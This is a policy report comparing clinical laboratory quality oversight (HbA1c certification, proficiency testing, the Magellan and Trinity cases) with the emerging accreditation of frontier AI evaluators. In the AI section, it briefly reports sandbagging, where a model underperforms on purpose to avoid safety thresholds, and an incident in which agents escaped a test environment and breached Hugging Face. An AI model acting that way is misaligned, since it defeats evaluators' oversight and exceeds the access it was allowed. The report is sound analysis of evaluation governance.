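An assay's accuracy can change from one production lot to the next, and NGSP normally tests one lot a year. Swenson estimated that a maker of desktop devices releases at least one lot a week. NGSP states on its list of certified methods that it does not intend to certify each lot, but a buyer who sees a product on the list could easily assume that every lot is certified.

In 2014 a manufacturer submitted data from six lots of what appeared to be one product. Three passed and three failed. The company then said the failed lots were a different version, which was not on the market. The committee couldn't tell whether this was true or whether the company had submitted several lots in the hope that one would pass. Another manufacturer had said that it waited for notice of certification before filling its reagent packs.

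Little proposed accepting only one lot, and failing the whole method if a company submitted several and any of them failed. Manufacturers must now use lots that are available to customers and state whether the method is on the market. These rules prevent the most obvious abuse, but a company can still test its lots privately and submit the best one.

Little suspected that some companies were doing this. According to NGSP's minutes of the 2024 meeting, Lenters-Westra reported that many certified desktop devices had performed badly in her laboratory, and asked whether certifying them was doing more harm than good. Sacks replied that the companies either could make a good product and chose not to deliver it to customers, or were manipulating the system.

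The full study supports her concern. Lenters-Westra and her colleagues tested 19 desktop devices, most of which they bought independently. According to NGSP's 2025 minutes, only five met the criteria of both NGSP and the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC), which runs a parallel certification program. Some had CVs as high as 15 percent. The researchers had far more experience with these devices than typical clinic staff, so poor handling is unlikely to explain the results.

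The problem is probably smaller in the United States. The FDA has cleared only a few desktop HbA1c devices for waived use, and its process includes an independent evaluation. Many of the devices Lenters-Westra evaluates come from Asia, and their makers can sell them in countries without such a process. For buyers there, the certificate may be the main evidence of quality.

The committee agreed in 2024 that requiring three lots for desktop devices was a good idea, but left the decision to a later vote. NGSP's published protocol requires three only after a failure. Three lots would help most if NGSP chose them. Suppose a company makes 50 lots a year and half of them would pass. If NGSP picked at random, one lot would pass half the time, and three lots would all pass only about 12 percent of the time. But a company that picks its own lots can find three of the 25 good ones almost as easily as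 one.

NGSP could also buy devices on the open market and test them without warning. Little objected that this would cost much more, especially if NGSP had to pay for the instruments. Sacks thought manufacturers would accept higher fees because losing the certificate would cost them more. That seems likely for products sold for diagnosis in the United States, where the certificate is legally required, but a company that sells cheap devices elsewhere might do without it.

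### Drift between certificates

NGSP does not monitor a manufacturer's product between certificates. It does monitor laboratories that seek its highest level of certification for research, by sending them ten samples every quarter. The IFCC program has manufacturers analyze its samples throughout the year, including hidden duplicates, which gives it a better chance of noticing a change in a product.

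HbA1c results from the Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210 analyzer drifted high in the United Kingdom and led to overdiagnosis of diabetes. Hospitals and external quality assessment programs, the British counterpart of PT, began reporting the bias in April 2024, according to *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025) from the MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator.

The company found several causes, including poor maintenance and blood carried over from one sample to the next. It also found that all its calibrator lots had met its own specifications. But *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* (Freeman, 2026) recounts that earlier lots had been near the lower end of the permitted range and recent ones had moved toward the upper end. Two lots can both meet the specification and still give noticeably different results. If a company allows a bias of up to 3 percent in either direction,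 a patient's result could rise by 6 percent from one acceptable lot to another.

Freeman puts the number of misdiagnosed people at 50,000 to 55,000. Pulse's *GPs with patients impacted by faulty diabetes tests to come forward* attributes the 55,000 figure to a BBC investigation and describes it as the number of people who will need further tests, which is a safer reading. The machines were in laboratories at 16 hospital trusts.

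Testing in laboratories and the hospitals' own checks exposed the bias, which an annual certificate could easily have missed. But detection did not end the problem quickly. Trinity issued a new calibrator in November 2024, seven months after the first reports, and in July 2025 MHRA said the bias might still be occurring in some laboratories. Freeman lists, as one possible contributing cause, the lack of clear responsibility for stopping testing after an error was reported.

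### A manufacturer that hid a defect

The certificate also depends on manufacturers being honest about what they know. Magellan Diagnostics, a Massachusetts company, made the LeadCare devices, which measure lead in blood. One model, LeadCare II, was used for more than half of all US blood lead tests from 2013 through 2017. *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, covers the company's criminal case.

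| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | While seeking FDA clearance for LeadCare Ultra, Magellan learns that it can give falsely low results |
| Late 2013 | Magellan puts the device on the market without telling FDA or customers |
| August 2014 | Customers discover the fault themselves and complain; Magellan has 30 days to report it to FDA but does not |
| November 2014 | Magellan advises customers to wait 24 hours before testing a sample, contrary to the instructions FDA had approved |
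| April 2015 | Magellan reports the LeadCare Ultra fault to FDA |
| November 2016 | Magellan tells FDA that LeadCare II has the same fault, which its own tests had indicated in 2013 |
| May 2017 | FDA warns against using LeadCare devices on blood drawn from a vein |

The fault affected tests on blood from a vein. FDA had no evidence of the same problem with blood from a finger or heel prick, which is how most LeadCare II users collected samples. Even so, prosecutors said tens of thousands of children and other patients had received falsely low results.

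Magellan pleaded guilty to two counts of introducing a misbranded device. In October 2024 a court ordered it to pay a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million to patients. Three former executives pleaded guilty in March 2025. *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements and FDCA* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) reports that the chief executive received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, the chief operating officer nine months and $20,000, and the head of quality assurance a year's probation, half of it in home detention, and $600. The sentences came more than 12 years after the company learned of the fault.

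PT would probably not have revealed the defect. FDA's *Safety Issue on Magellan Diagnostics LeadCare Testing Systems* traces part of the error to the rubber stoppers of certain blood collection tubes. A chemical in the stoppers could release gases into the blood, where they bound to the lead and kept the device from detecting some of it. A PT program sends material in its own vials, so the samples may never touch those stoppers. The samples also spend a day or more in the mail, and Magellan's advice to wait 24 hours suggests the company thought the error was worst in fresh blood. Peer-group grading could have hidden any remaining error, since all the users had the same device.

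A laboratory could have found the fault by drawing a patient's blood into an ordinary tube, dividing it, and sending half to another laboratory that used a different method, such as mass spectrometry. Certification like NGSP's could also have revealed it, but only if the samples were fresh blood collected in the tubes that customers used. Since manufacturers may collect the samples themselves, a company that knew about the problem could have avoided those tubes.

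But Magellan already had the relevant test results and did not disclose them, so more testing by the company would not have helped patients. Magellan was legally required to report, yet customers found the fault before the company told FDA about it.

### Cholesterol and the European traceability rule

Cholesterol has a certification program similar to NGSP's. CDC coordinates a network of reference laboratories that compare manufacturers' assays with reference methods. For total cholesterol, the criteria are a bias of no more than 3 percent and a CV of no more than 3 percent. Certification is voluntary, and FDA has not made it a condition of sale for cholesterol assays, as it has for HbA1c assays used in diagnosis.

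The European Union's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices requires manufacturers to ensure that the values they assign to calibrators are traceable to suitable higher-order reference methods or materials. This means that a documented chain of comparisons must link the calibrator in the box to the best available standard. The requirement isn't limited to one analyte, but the regulation sets no general maximum error and doesn't require an annual comparison like NGSP's. For many analytes, no reference method exists.

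### Tests that laboratories make themselves

Some laboratories design their own tests and run them only in-house. These laboratory-developed tests have no separate manufacturer to certify. Hospitals and specialist companies use them widely, for example in genetics and for rare diseases, where a commercial kit may not exist.

FDA long maintained that laboratory-developed tests were medical devices but generally chose not to enforce device law against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy in stages over four years. Laboratory trade and professional groups sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal district court in Texas struck the rule down. The judge held that these tests are professional services, not devices, and that Congress had given CMS oversight of laboratories through CLIA. FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

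Under the ruling, the manufacturer-level requirement applies only to those who sell a product. A company that sells an HbA1c assay for diagnosis needs a certificate every year, but a hospital laboratory that builds its own assay for the same purpose does not. NGSP advises laboratories with uncertified methods to show that their results are traceable to the diabetes trial. It also offers them certification on the same terms as manufacturers, but they can decline.

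For an analyte on the federal list, PT fills much of this gap. It may work better for a laboratory-developed test than for a commercial one, because a laboratory that is the only user of its method can't be graded against peers with the same bias. But many laboratory-developed tests measure analytes that are not on the list, and for those the laboratory checks its own product.

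## Which lever improved laboratory results

No one seems to have tested either lever in a controlled trial. Researchers have had to compare failure rates and survey results over time, while instruments, staff and the mix of laboratories were also changing. The figures suggest that mandatory proficiency testing mainly improved weak laboratories, and that certification mainly made the results of different HbA1c products agree more closely. But certification owed part of its success to the surveys that laboratories were taking.

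### Who failed in 1994

All laboratories that ran tests on the federal list had to join a proficiency testing program by January 1, 1994. Of the 154,721 laboratories registered by August 1995, only 11 percent had been covered by the earlier federal regulations.

*Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* (1996), by CDC staff, compares hospital and independent laboratories, which earlier rules had covered, with newly regulated ones. It uses about 1.2 million first-year scores from 17,058 laboratories in the seven largest PT programs.

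| Type of laboratory | Share of the sample | Satisfactory testing events | Failure rates on the 10 tests most common in doctors' offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and independent | 43% | 97% | 1.2 to 5.3% |
| Doctors' offices | 36% | 89% | 4.1 to 15.9% |
| Other newly regulated sites | 21% | 94% | 2.1 to 11.6% |

The odds of failing proficiency testing for hemoglobin were six times as high in doctors' offices as in hospital and independent laboratories, and for cholesterol they were 4.9 times as high. The journal version of the study, *Variation in Proficiency Testing Performance by Testing Site*, merged the two newly regulated groups. Peterson and colleagues give the merged group's rate of satisfactory events as 91 percent.

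Regulation may explain part of this gap, but a single year of data can't show how much. CDC suggested that the newly regulated laboratories might have lacked expertise or experience with PT. The sample also left out laboratories whose scores went to private accreditors, which tended to perform better. *The Validity of Proficiency Testing* (Lawson, Tholen and colleagues, 1995) reports that in CAP's 1994 chemistry surveys, laboratories accredited by CAP got 0.74 percent of results wrong, while the others got 1.71 percent wrong. The true gap between hospitals and doctors' offices may therefore have been wider than CDC reported.

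### Ten years of falling failure rates

The American Proficiency Institute runs a PT program for doctors' offices, clinics and hospitals with fewer than 200 beds, the group with the most room to improve. *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States* (Edson, 2005) compared the failure rates of the institute's customers in 1994 and 2004.

| Test | Laboratories that failed in 1994 | Laboratories that failed in 2004 |
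|---|---|---|
| Positive urine culture | 35% | 7.3% |
| Positive gonorrhea culture | Over 23% | 6% |
| Positive throat culture | Nearly 15% | Under 3% |
| Strep A antigen | 10% | Nearly 1% |
| Cholesterol | Nearly 19% | 3.2% |

National data show a similar pattern. Peterson and colleagues cite an unpublished CDC review of the scores that PT programs reported to the government from 1994 through 2005, which found improvement for most analytes. Howerton and colleagues later published a national analysis covering data through 2006.

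GAO measured the share of laboratories that became unsuccessful, rather than the share that failed a single event, and found a less encouraging trend at hospitals. From 1999 through 2003, the unsuccessful share rose from 4.1 to 6.8 percent among laboratories inspected by CAP and from 6.6 to 7.8 percent among those inspected by the Joint Commission, both of which mainly inspect hospital laboratories. It fell among laboratories inspected by COLA and the states, which mostly visit doctors' offices.

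GAO's measure is hard to compare across laboratories because a laboratory that runs more tests has more chances to fail. Suppose a laboratory has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsuccessful on each analyte in a given year, independently of the others. A doctor's office that tests 10 analytes then has about a 1 percent chance of at least one failure, while a hospital that tests 60 has almost a 6 percent chance. Hospital laboratories could therefore look worse over time just by running more of the listed tests, and GAO's figures don't show whether they did.

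COLA's chief executive, Douglas Beigel, objected that GAO had ignored evidence of progress. He said serious deficiencies had generally declined at laboratories COLA had inspected over several years, the trade magazine CLP (2006) reported. COLA had an interest in that conclusion, and laboratories that stay with an accreditor for years may be better than those that leave. GAO's result is still a reason to doubt that PT kept improving hospital laboratories, many of which had taken part in it since before CLIA.

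### How failure rates can fall without better testing

Some weak laboratories stopped taking the test, which can lower the failure rate even if no laboratory improves. Many doctors' offices switched to waived tests, which helps explain why the share of laboratories subject to PT fell from about 30 to 19 percent. Suppose 30 of 100 laboratories are weak and fail 20 percent of events, while the other 70 fail 3 percent. The overall failure rate is 8.1 percent. If 20 of the weak laboratories switch to waived tests, the rate among the remaining 80 is 5.1 percent, more than a third lower, and the 20 that switched no longer face any PT.

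Edson's comparison has this problem, because it covers whichever laboratories were enrolled each year. But departures are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Departures alone could have cut the cholesterol failure rate from 19 to 3.2 percent only if at least 16 of every 100 laboratories had left, all of them from the group that failed.

Practice at taking the test also raises scores. CMS found no failures in 69.4 percent of scores in 1995 and 87.4 percent in 1996. Laboratories are very unlikely to have become that much more accurate in one year, and CMS described the gains as consistent with the start-up of the program.

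Lawson and colleagues reported a slower version of the same effect in EXCEL, one of CAP's PT programs. In routine chemistry, laboratories got 7.4 percent of results wrong in their first year and 5.6 percent in their fourth, with no further gain after that. In common immunology tests, the error rate fell from 8.4 percent in the first year to 4.9 percent after more than four years. Peterson and colleagues attribute the first three or four years of improvement to laboratories learning how to do PT, and the slower gains that followed to better testing.

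Laboratories also bought better products. One recent example is testing for types of human papillomavirus (HPV), some of which cause cervical cancer. *Global Performance of Human Papillomavirus Typing, Screening, and Evaluation* reports that the share of laboratories' result sets that were fully proficient rose from 26.0 percent in 2008 to 81.1 percent in 2024, while the share produced with commercial tests rose from 60.0 to 88.8 percent. These totals can't separate the effects of practice and better products. Products don't fully explain the improvement, though, because in 2019 only 47.3 percent of result sets were fully proficient even though 80 percent came from commercial tests.

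Finally, some of the improvement came before PT became mandatory for everyone. From 1991 to 1994, the share of wrong chemistry results in CAP's surveys fell by 46 percent at accredited laboratories and by 35 percent at the others. Some of the later decline in errors would probably have happened without the requirement.

### Signs that PT improved testing

Peterson and colleagues found no study that unequivocally shows that proficiency testing reduces errors on patients' samples. The evidence for it is indirect and is stronger for some claims than for others.

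PT seems to identify laboratories with lasting problems. Lawson and colleagues followed 5,017 laboratories in CAP's chemistry surveys from 1992 to 1994. If performance had been random, 0.8 percent of them would have been in the lowest group all three years, but 5.1 percent were. A laboratory's bias on the survey also correlated with its bias in internal quality control, the checks it runs on its own instruments. The correlation was 0.79 for glucose and 0.49 for the liver enzyme AST.

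Failing a proficiency test can also lead laboratories to fix problems. Peterson and colleagues describe a CAP study in which half of the investigations into repeated failures found and corrected a problem with instruments, methods or other technical aspects of testing. Laboratory directors blamed the survey's format or materials for only 4.4 percent of failures. A 1994 Wisconsin study found that laboratories tended to do better after a failure, but this is weaker evidence because a laboratory that fails through bad luck will usually do better next time anyway.

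The microbiology results are perhaps the best sign that staff improved. Reading a culture depends heavily on the person doing it, so better instruments are less likely to explain the drop in urine culture failures from 35 to 7.3 percent than to explain the gains in cholesterol testing. Proficiency testing (PT) probably made the weakest laboratories more accurate, but nobody knows by how much. Peterson and colleagues recommended following the same laboratories for several years and comparing their PT scores with their errors on patients' samples.

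### HbA1c improved before federal PT

HbA1c is useful for comparing the levers because certification arrived decades before federal PT. In 1993, some laboratories reported HbA1c, some reported HbA1, a broader measure, and others reported total glycated hemoglobin. NGSP says they all reported HbA1c by 2004. According to the minutes of its 2025 committee meeting, variability among methods "improved dramatically from 1993 to 2014" and more subtly since then.

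Rohlfing lists the CV across all laboratories for every graded sample in CAP's main survey since 2010. The table shows the average for each year. The samples differ from year to year, so small changes mean little.

| Year | Average CV across all laboratories | Limits in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.9% | CAP tightened its limit to 8% that year |
| 2014 | 3.6% | CAP and NGSP both moved to 6% that year |
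| 2016 | 3.0% | No change |
| 2018 | 3.0% | No change |
| 2022 | 2.5% | NGSP had moved to 5% in 2019; CAP stayed at 6% |
| 2024 | 2.8% | No change |
| 2025 | 2.6% | Federal PT began, with a limit of 8% |
| 2026, first two surveys | 2.7% | No change |

The average result also became more accurate. On a 2010 sample with a reference value of 5.9, laboratories reported an average of 6.03. In the second survey of 2026, the average was within 0.01 of the reference value on all five samples.

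Nearly all of this improvement came before federal PT for HbA1c became mandatory in 2025. Most of it also came without a legal requirement for manufacturers to certify their assays. FDA began requiring yearly certification in 2013, and only for assays sold for diagnosis.

Federal PT has had no clear effect on results in CAP's survey so far. The CV was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, but it was even lower in 2022. Many users of desktop devices also moved to a separate CAP survey in 2025, so the 2025 participants were a different group. There was little reason to expect an effect, because these laboratories were already working to a stricter limit than the federal one.

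Any benefit is more likely to appear in other PT programs. According to Medical Lab Management's *A Primer on 2024 CAP Chemistry Standards*, the American Proficiency Institute used to accept HbA1c results within 20 percent of the target. For a target of 7.0, it would have passed anything from 5.6 to 8.4, including results well below the 6.5 cutoff for diabetes. The federal limit is much tighter.

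### How much credit certification deserves

Laboratories were taking PT throughout the period in which HbA1c results improved, so certification may not explain all of the improvement. CAP required the laboratories it accredited to take PT for many analytes that were not on the federal list, which made PT mandatory in practice for any laboratory that needed CAP's accreditation. Peterson and colleagues report that CAP monitored 423 graded analytes in 2005, of which only 97 were federally regulated.

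CAP's survey also gave manufacturers a commercial reason to fix their products, apart from any certificate. Once CAP began grading against reference values in 2007, a biased product could cause laboratories that used it to fail. NGSP publishes the results for each product, and Rohlfing advises laboratories to avoid methods with high CVs or a consistently large bias.

The largest drop in the table came between 2014 and 2016, just after CAP and NGSP had both tightened their limits to 6 percent, so the timing doesn't show clearly which lever caused it. The years after 2019 are more informative because only NGSP moved to 5 percent. The average CV fell from 3.0 percent in 2018 to 2.5 percent in 2022, which suggests that certification had an effect of its own.

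But CAP had been planning to adopt a 5 percent limit in 2020, and NGSP minutes show that the committee chose its 2019 criterion to match. From 2018, CAP also gave laboratories an "educational grade" that showed how they would do under the planned limit. Manufacturers and laboratories had reason to prepare for the stricter limit, which CAP never adopted. The CV then rose again to 2.8 percent by 2024, although NGSP had not loosened its criterion.

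Results from abroad give certification somewhat more support. EurA1c, an annual comparison of HbA1c surveys, included 4,284 laboratories in 23 countries in 2024. According to NGSP, Sacks said their overall performance matched that of CAP's participants. CLIA does not apply to those laboratories, but many buy from the same manufacturers. They also take part in national surveys, so their results can't show what certification would achieve without PT.

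A survey may achieve little if manufacturers don't act, as with tests for insulin and C-peptide, a marker of how much insulin the body makes. CAP's *2026 ABGIC A Accuracy Based Glucose Insulin and C Peptide* (2026) concluded that manufacturers still needed to make their methods agree. CAP, which can measure the disagreement between products but cannot recalibrate them, said that it would "continue to advocate" for this.

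Certification, together with surveys graded against reference values, most plausibly explains the improvement in HbA1c testing. Federal PT cannot explain it, but PT in general may well have been essential, because it showed buyers and manufacturers which products gave wrong results.

### Where the remaining disagreement comes from

Rohlfing's figures for the second survey of 2026 make it possible to estimate how much each lever could still improve. The results vary for two reasons: products have different averages, and laboratories that use the same product differ from one another. If each product counts in proportion to its number of laboratories, the two sources add up:

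Total variance = variance between product averages + average variance within products

For the sample with a reference value of 6.34, close to the cutoff for diabetes, this gives 0.0099 + 0.0164 = 0.0263. Its square root is 0.16, which matches the standard deviation Rohlfing reports for all laboratories.

| Reference value | Share of variance between products | Share among laboratories with the same product |
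|---|---|---|
| 6.34 | 38% | 62% |
| 9.71 | 52% | 48% |

Differences between products therefore still account for about two-fifths of the variance near the cutoff and half of it at high values. If Tosoh removed the bias of a single product, the G8, the CV across all laboratories on the 9.71 sample would fall from about 2.6 to 2.2 percent. To achieve the same reduction with the products as they are, laboratories would have to cut the variance within product groups by nearly two-thirds.

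Some of the variance within a product group may come from the manufacturer's products rather than the laboratories' work. Rohlfing notes that laboratories often use different lots of reagents and calibrators, and sometimes different models of instrument.

Some PT failures, however, have nothing to do with measurement. Sacks told manufacturers in 2024 that most failures on CAP's HbA1c survey were transcription errors. Preventing these errors would raise PT scores, but it would help patients only if staff also made them when reporting patients' results.

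### Why each lever needs the other

Each kind of error calls for a different remedy.

| Source of error | What can correct it |
|---|---|
| One laboratory calibrates badly, stores reagents wrongly or makes mistakes in diluting samples | PT, because the laboratory can fix the fault after it fails |
| A product is biased for everyone who uses it | Certification, because the manufacturer can fix the fault for all its customers |
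| A product changes from lot to lot | PT can reveal the change, but the manufacturer has to correct it |
| A nurse mislabels the tube | Neither, since the error happens before the analysis |

PT can push a manufacturer to correct a biased product, but only indirectly. The program has to grade against reference values, and enough customers have to complain or switch. For HbA1c, the reference values come from the same NGSP network that certifies the products. Without that network, CAP would probably have had to keep grading by peer group.

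Certification depends on PT to show how products perform after they leave the factory. Little advised laboratories choosing a product to look at survey data as well as the certificate. Sellers of desktop devices can more easily rely on the certificate alone, because most of their customers don't take PT.

CAP's 2024 survey included only two desktop devices, and Little said both generally performed well. According to NGSP, one had recently had problems with certain lots, and the problems showed up in the PT results. A yearly test of one lot could easily have missed them.

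PT is informative only if laboratories use the same product for the survey as for their patients. Lenters-Westra described a commercial laboratory in Korea that ran thousands of patients' samples with one type of HbA1c method but used another for CAP's samples. It correctly told CAP which method it had used on the survey. Its survey results therefore did not measure the accuracy of its patients' tests, and the maker of the assay it used for patients could not learn from them how that product was performing. CLIA forbids this practice in the United States, but certifying either product would not have prevented it.

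## Who tests frontier AI models, and what an accreditation could be tied to

CLIA works partly because laboratories are mostly separate from manufacturers and can't operate without a certificate. Frontier AI testing has comparable roles, but one organization often fills several of them, and nobody needs a certificate to test a model.

### The clinical roles in AI terms

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's computer network. The developer gives access to the model to an evaluator, an organization that tests AI models and reports on their capabilities or risks. The evaluator picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. Here, each task is to break into one of 40 practice networks. A harness, the software that runs the model on the tasks, gives the model instructions and tools, and limits the time for each attempt. An automated grader, often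 another AI model, judges whether each attempt succeeded. If the model gets into 12 of the 40 networks, the evaluator reports a success rate of 30 percent, and the developer uses that figure to decide which safeguards the model needs before release.

| Clinical testing | Frontier AI testing |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | Evaluator |
| Specimen | Model under test |
| Assay manufacturer | Makers of benchmarks, harnesses and automated graders |
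| Clinic that collects the specimen | AI developer, which often tests the model as well |
| Doctor who acts on the result | The developer, its customers and regulators |
| Accrediting organization | A few new schemes, mostly for other kinds of AI testing |
| PT program and CMS | No established equivalent |

As with HbA1c, errors can come from the evaluator or from the harness it uses. If an evaluator sets too short a time limit, its result will be too low, and a more careful evaluator will get a higher one. If the harness has a bug that cuts off long attempts, everyone who uses it will get results that are too low, and their results will agree.

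### Where the comparison fails

Evaluators often design the tests they run. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay based on interviews with people in the field, gives the example of a car-industry client worried that an AI system might distract drivers. No benchmark covers that risk, so Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, has to devise a test. The clinical equivalent is a laboratory-developed test, which has no separate manufacturer to certify.

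Evaluators also often have no true value to compare a result with. A reference laboratory can establish that a blood sample has an HbA1c of 7.0, but Chowdhury told Fathom that she has to help clients define what "good" means every time. For dangerous capabilities, the result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. With better tools or more attempts, the same model might get into 20 of the 40 networks instead of 12, so a low score can be due to a weak evaluator rather than a weak model.

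Models can also react to the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached the software repository Hugging Face to complete a task (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). An accreditation for evaluators would therefore have to cover containment as well as accuracy, much as clinical laboratories have safety rules for infectious samples.

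Results also go out of date quickly because developers often change a model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues expect that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

The most troublesome difference is that a developer that wants to release a model gains from a reassuring result, whereas a patient rarely gains from a wrong HbA1c result. The developer also decides which outsiders can test the model, how much they can see and how long they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A closer comparison might be a workplace drug test in which the employee chooses the laboratory and decides how large a sample to provide.

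### Who does the testing, and who pays for it

Developers do much of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are developers, describes two stages of risk assessment: establishing what a model can do, then checking whether the safeguards are adequate. Internal teams carry out both, and third parties can support them "where appropriate".

An accreditation that covered only outside evaluators would therefore miss many of the most important tests. CLIA avoids a similar gap by covering doctors' offices that test their own patients.

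Governments run their own taxpayer-funded testing institutes. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of such institutes, has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The first guidance from the network's members covers topics such as what evaluators should disclose and, according to UK AISI, what they should prioritize when time and computing power are short.

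Nonprofits such as METR also test frontier models, and philanthropy covers part of the cost of independent testing. Companies do the same work commercially. Scale AI announced an agreement under which the US institute would help create benchmarks and Scale would run the tests. Developers could then choose whether to share their results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones. By contrast, a clinical laboratory must let its PT program send every score to the government.

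When the developer pays, the evaluator may worry about losing the next contract. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. If its clients all paid the same amount, an evaluator would need at least seven to stay below 15 percent and 11 to stay below 10 percent. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for outside tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI evaluators, or that they could take on other kinds of work.

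Another option is to stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that companies would pay into. To qualify for money from it, an assessor would need strong internal security and a track record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). These criteria amount to a form of accreditation, which assessors would seek in order to get the fund's money.

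### What the existing schemes check

Singapore has gone furthest in accrediting AI testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and accredited the first five firms on October 14: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that each firm is accredited for one year and only for particular kinds of testing.

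AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The foundation compares the testing services a firm says it offers with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on large language models. It also checks the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether its stated line of business matches what it can do. The program is for firms that test generative AI applications, such as a bank's chatbot. This work differs from testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release.

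CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched a standard for the security testing of AI systems in August 2026. Its criteria include technical expertise, staff competence, methods, quality controls and the evidence behind a provider's conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). A provider must already have CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) or apply for it at the same time.

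Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, a developer's payment must not depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators should also be free to choose their methods and measures instead of having to confirm the developer's. The forum recommends these standards as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. The standards protect an evaluator's independence, which does not guarantee correct results.

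Brundage and colleagues themselves propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with more reliance on what the company tells the auditor | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information and a look at risks across the whole company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
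| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checking than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels mainly measure how far the auditor has to trust the developer, not how often the auditor's own tests give the right answer. An auditor with full access to a model could still use a harness that cuts off long attempts.

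Brundage and colleagues also recommend an accreditation program for auditors, with different tiers and specialties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and would certify auditors, review the quality of their work and revoke credentials. Reviewing past audits resembles the validation inspections that CMS uses to check accreditors. Such reviews can reveal poor work, but they depend on an examiner's judgment rather than a known answer.

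| Scheme | Main checks | Graded test on samples with known answers in its published description? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's program | Testing services, track record, finances and capacity | No |
| CREST's standard | Expertise, methods, quality controls and evidence | No |
| AEF-1 | Independence, disclosure and freedom to choose methods | No |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposed oversight body | Auditors' credentials and the quality of their audits | No |

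Singapore's program probably comes closest to a performance test, because its assessors validate specific services instead of relying on general credentials. The AI Verify Foundation says the accredited firms have "demonstrated technical competency". But a firm can demonstrate competence with past reports or a prepared example, and neither shows what the firm would find in an unfamiliar system. The House committee behind CLIA likewise distinguished checking a laboratory's potential for accuracy from testing its results.

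The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a graded test of AI models. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), participants can submit a model, and NIST tests it on data that no model has seen in training, then publishes the results. These results could help an evaluator check its own findings about the same model, but the program does not grade evaluators.

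### The Illinois audit

A certificate for evaluators would have little force unless a law, a contract or a large customer required it. The strongest candidate in US law is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Illinois enacted in July 2026. The final votes were 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Act requires an annual independent audit of every large frontier developer from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year and it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains who may do the audit:

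- The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but payment can't depend on the results.

As far as the law firms' detailed accounts show, the Act doesn't specify a certificate that auditors must hold to prove competence, so the developer seems to make the first judgment about who qualifies. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of candidates, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. A respected accreditation would give auditors a convenient way to show competence.

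The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Such standards hardly exist yet for frontier AI. A standard that most auditors adopted before 2028 could therefore acquire legal weight in Illinois without new legislation.

But the Illinois auditor's role is closer to a CLIA inspector's than to a laboratory's. The auditor has to establish whether the developer complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. Law firms describe the scope differently. Cooley (2026) refers to compliance with the Act, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that covers the section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Under either reading, an auditor could confirm that a developer had hired an evaluator without finding out whether the evaluator's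 results were right.

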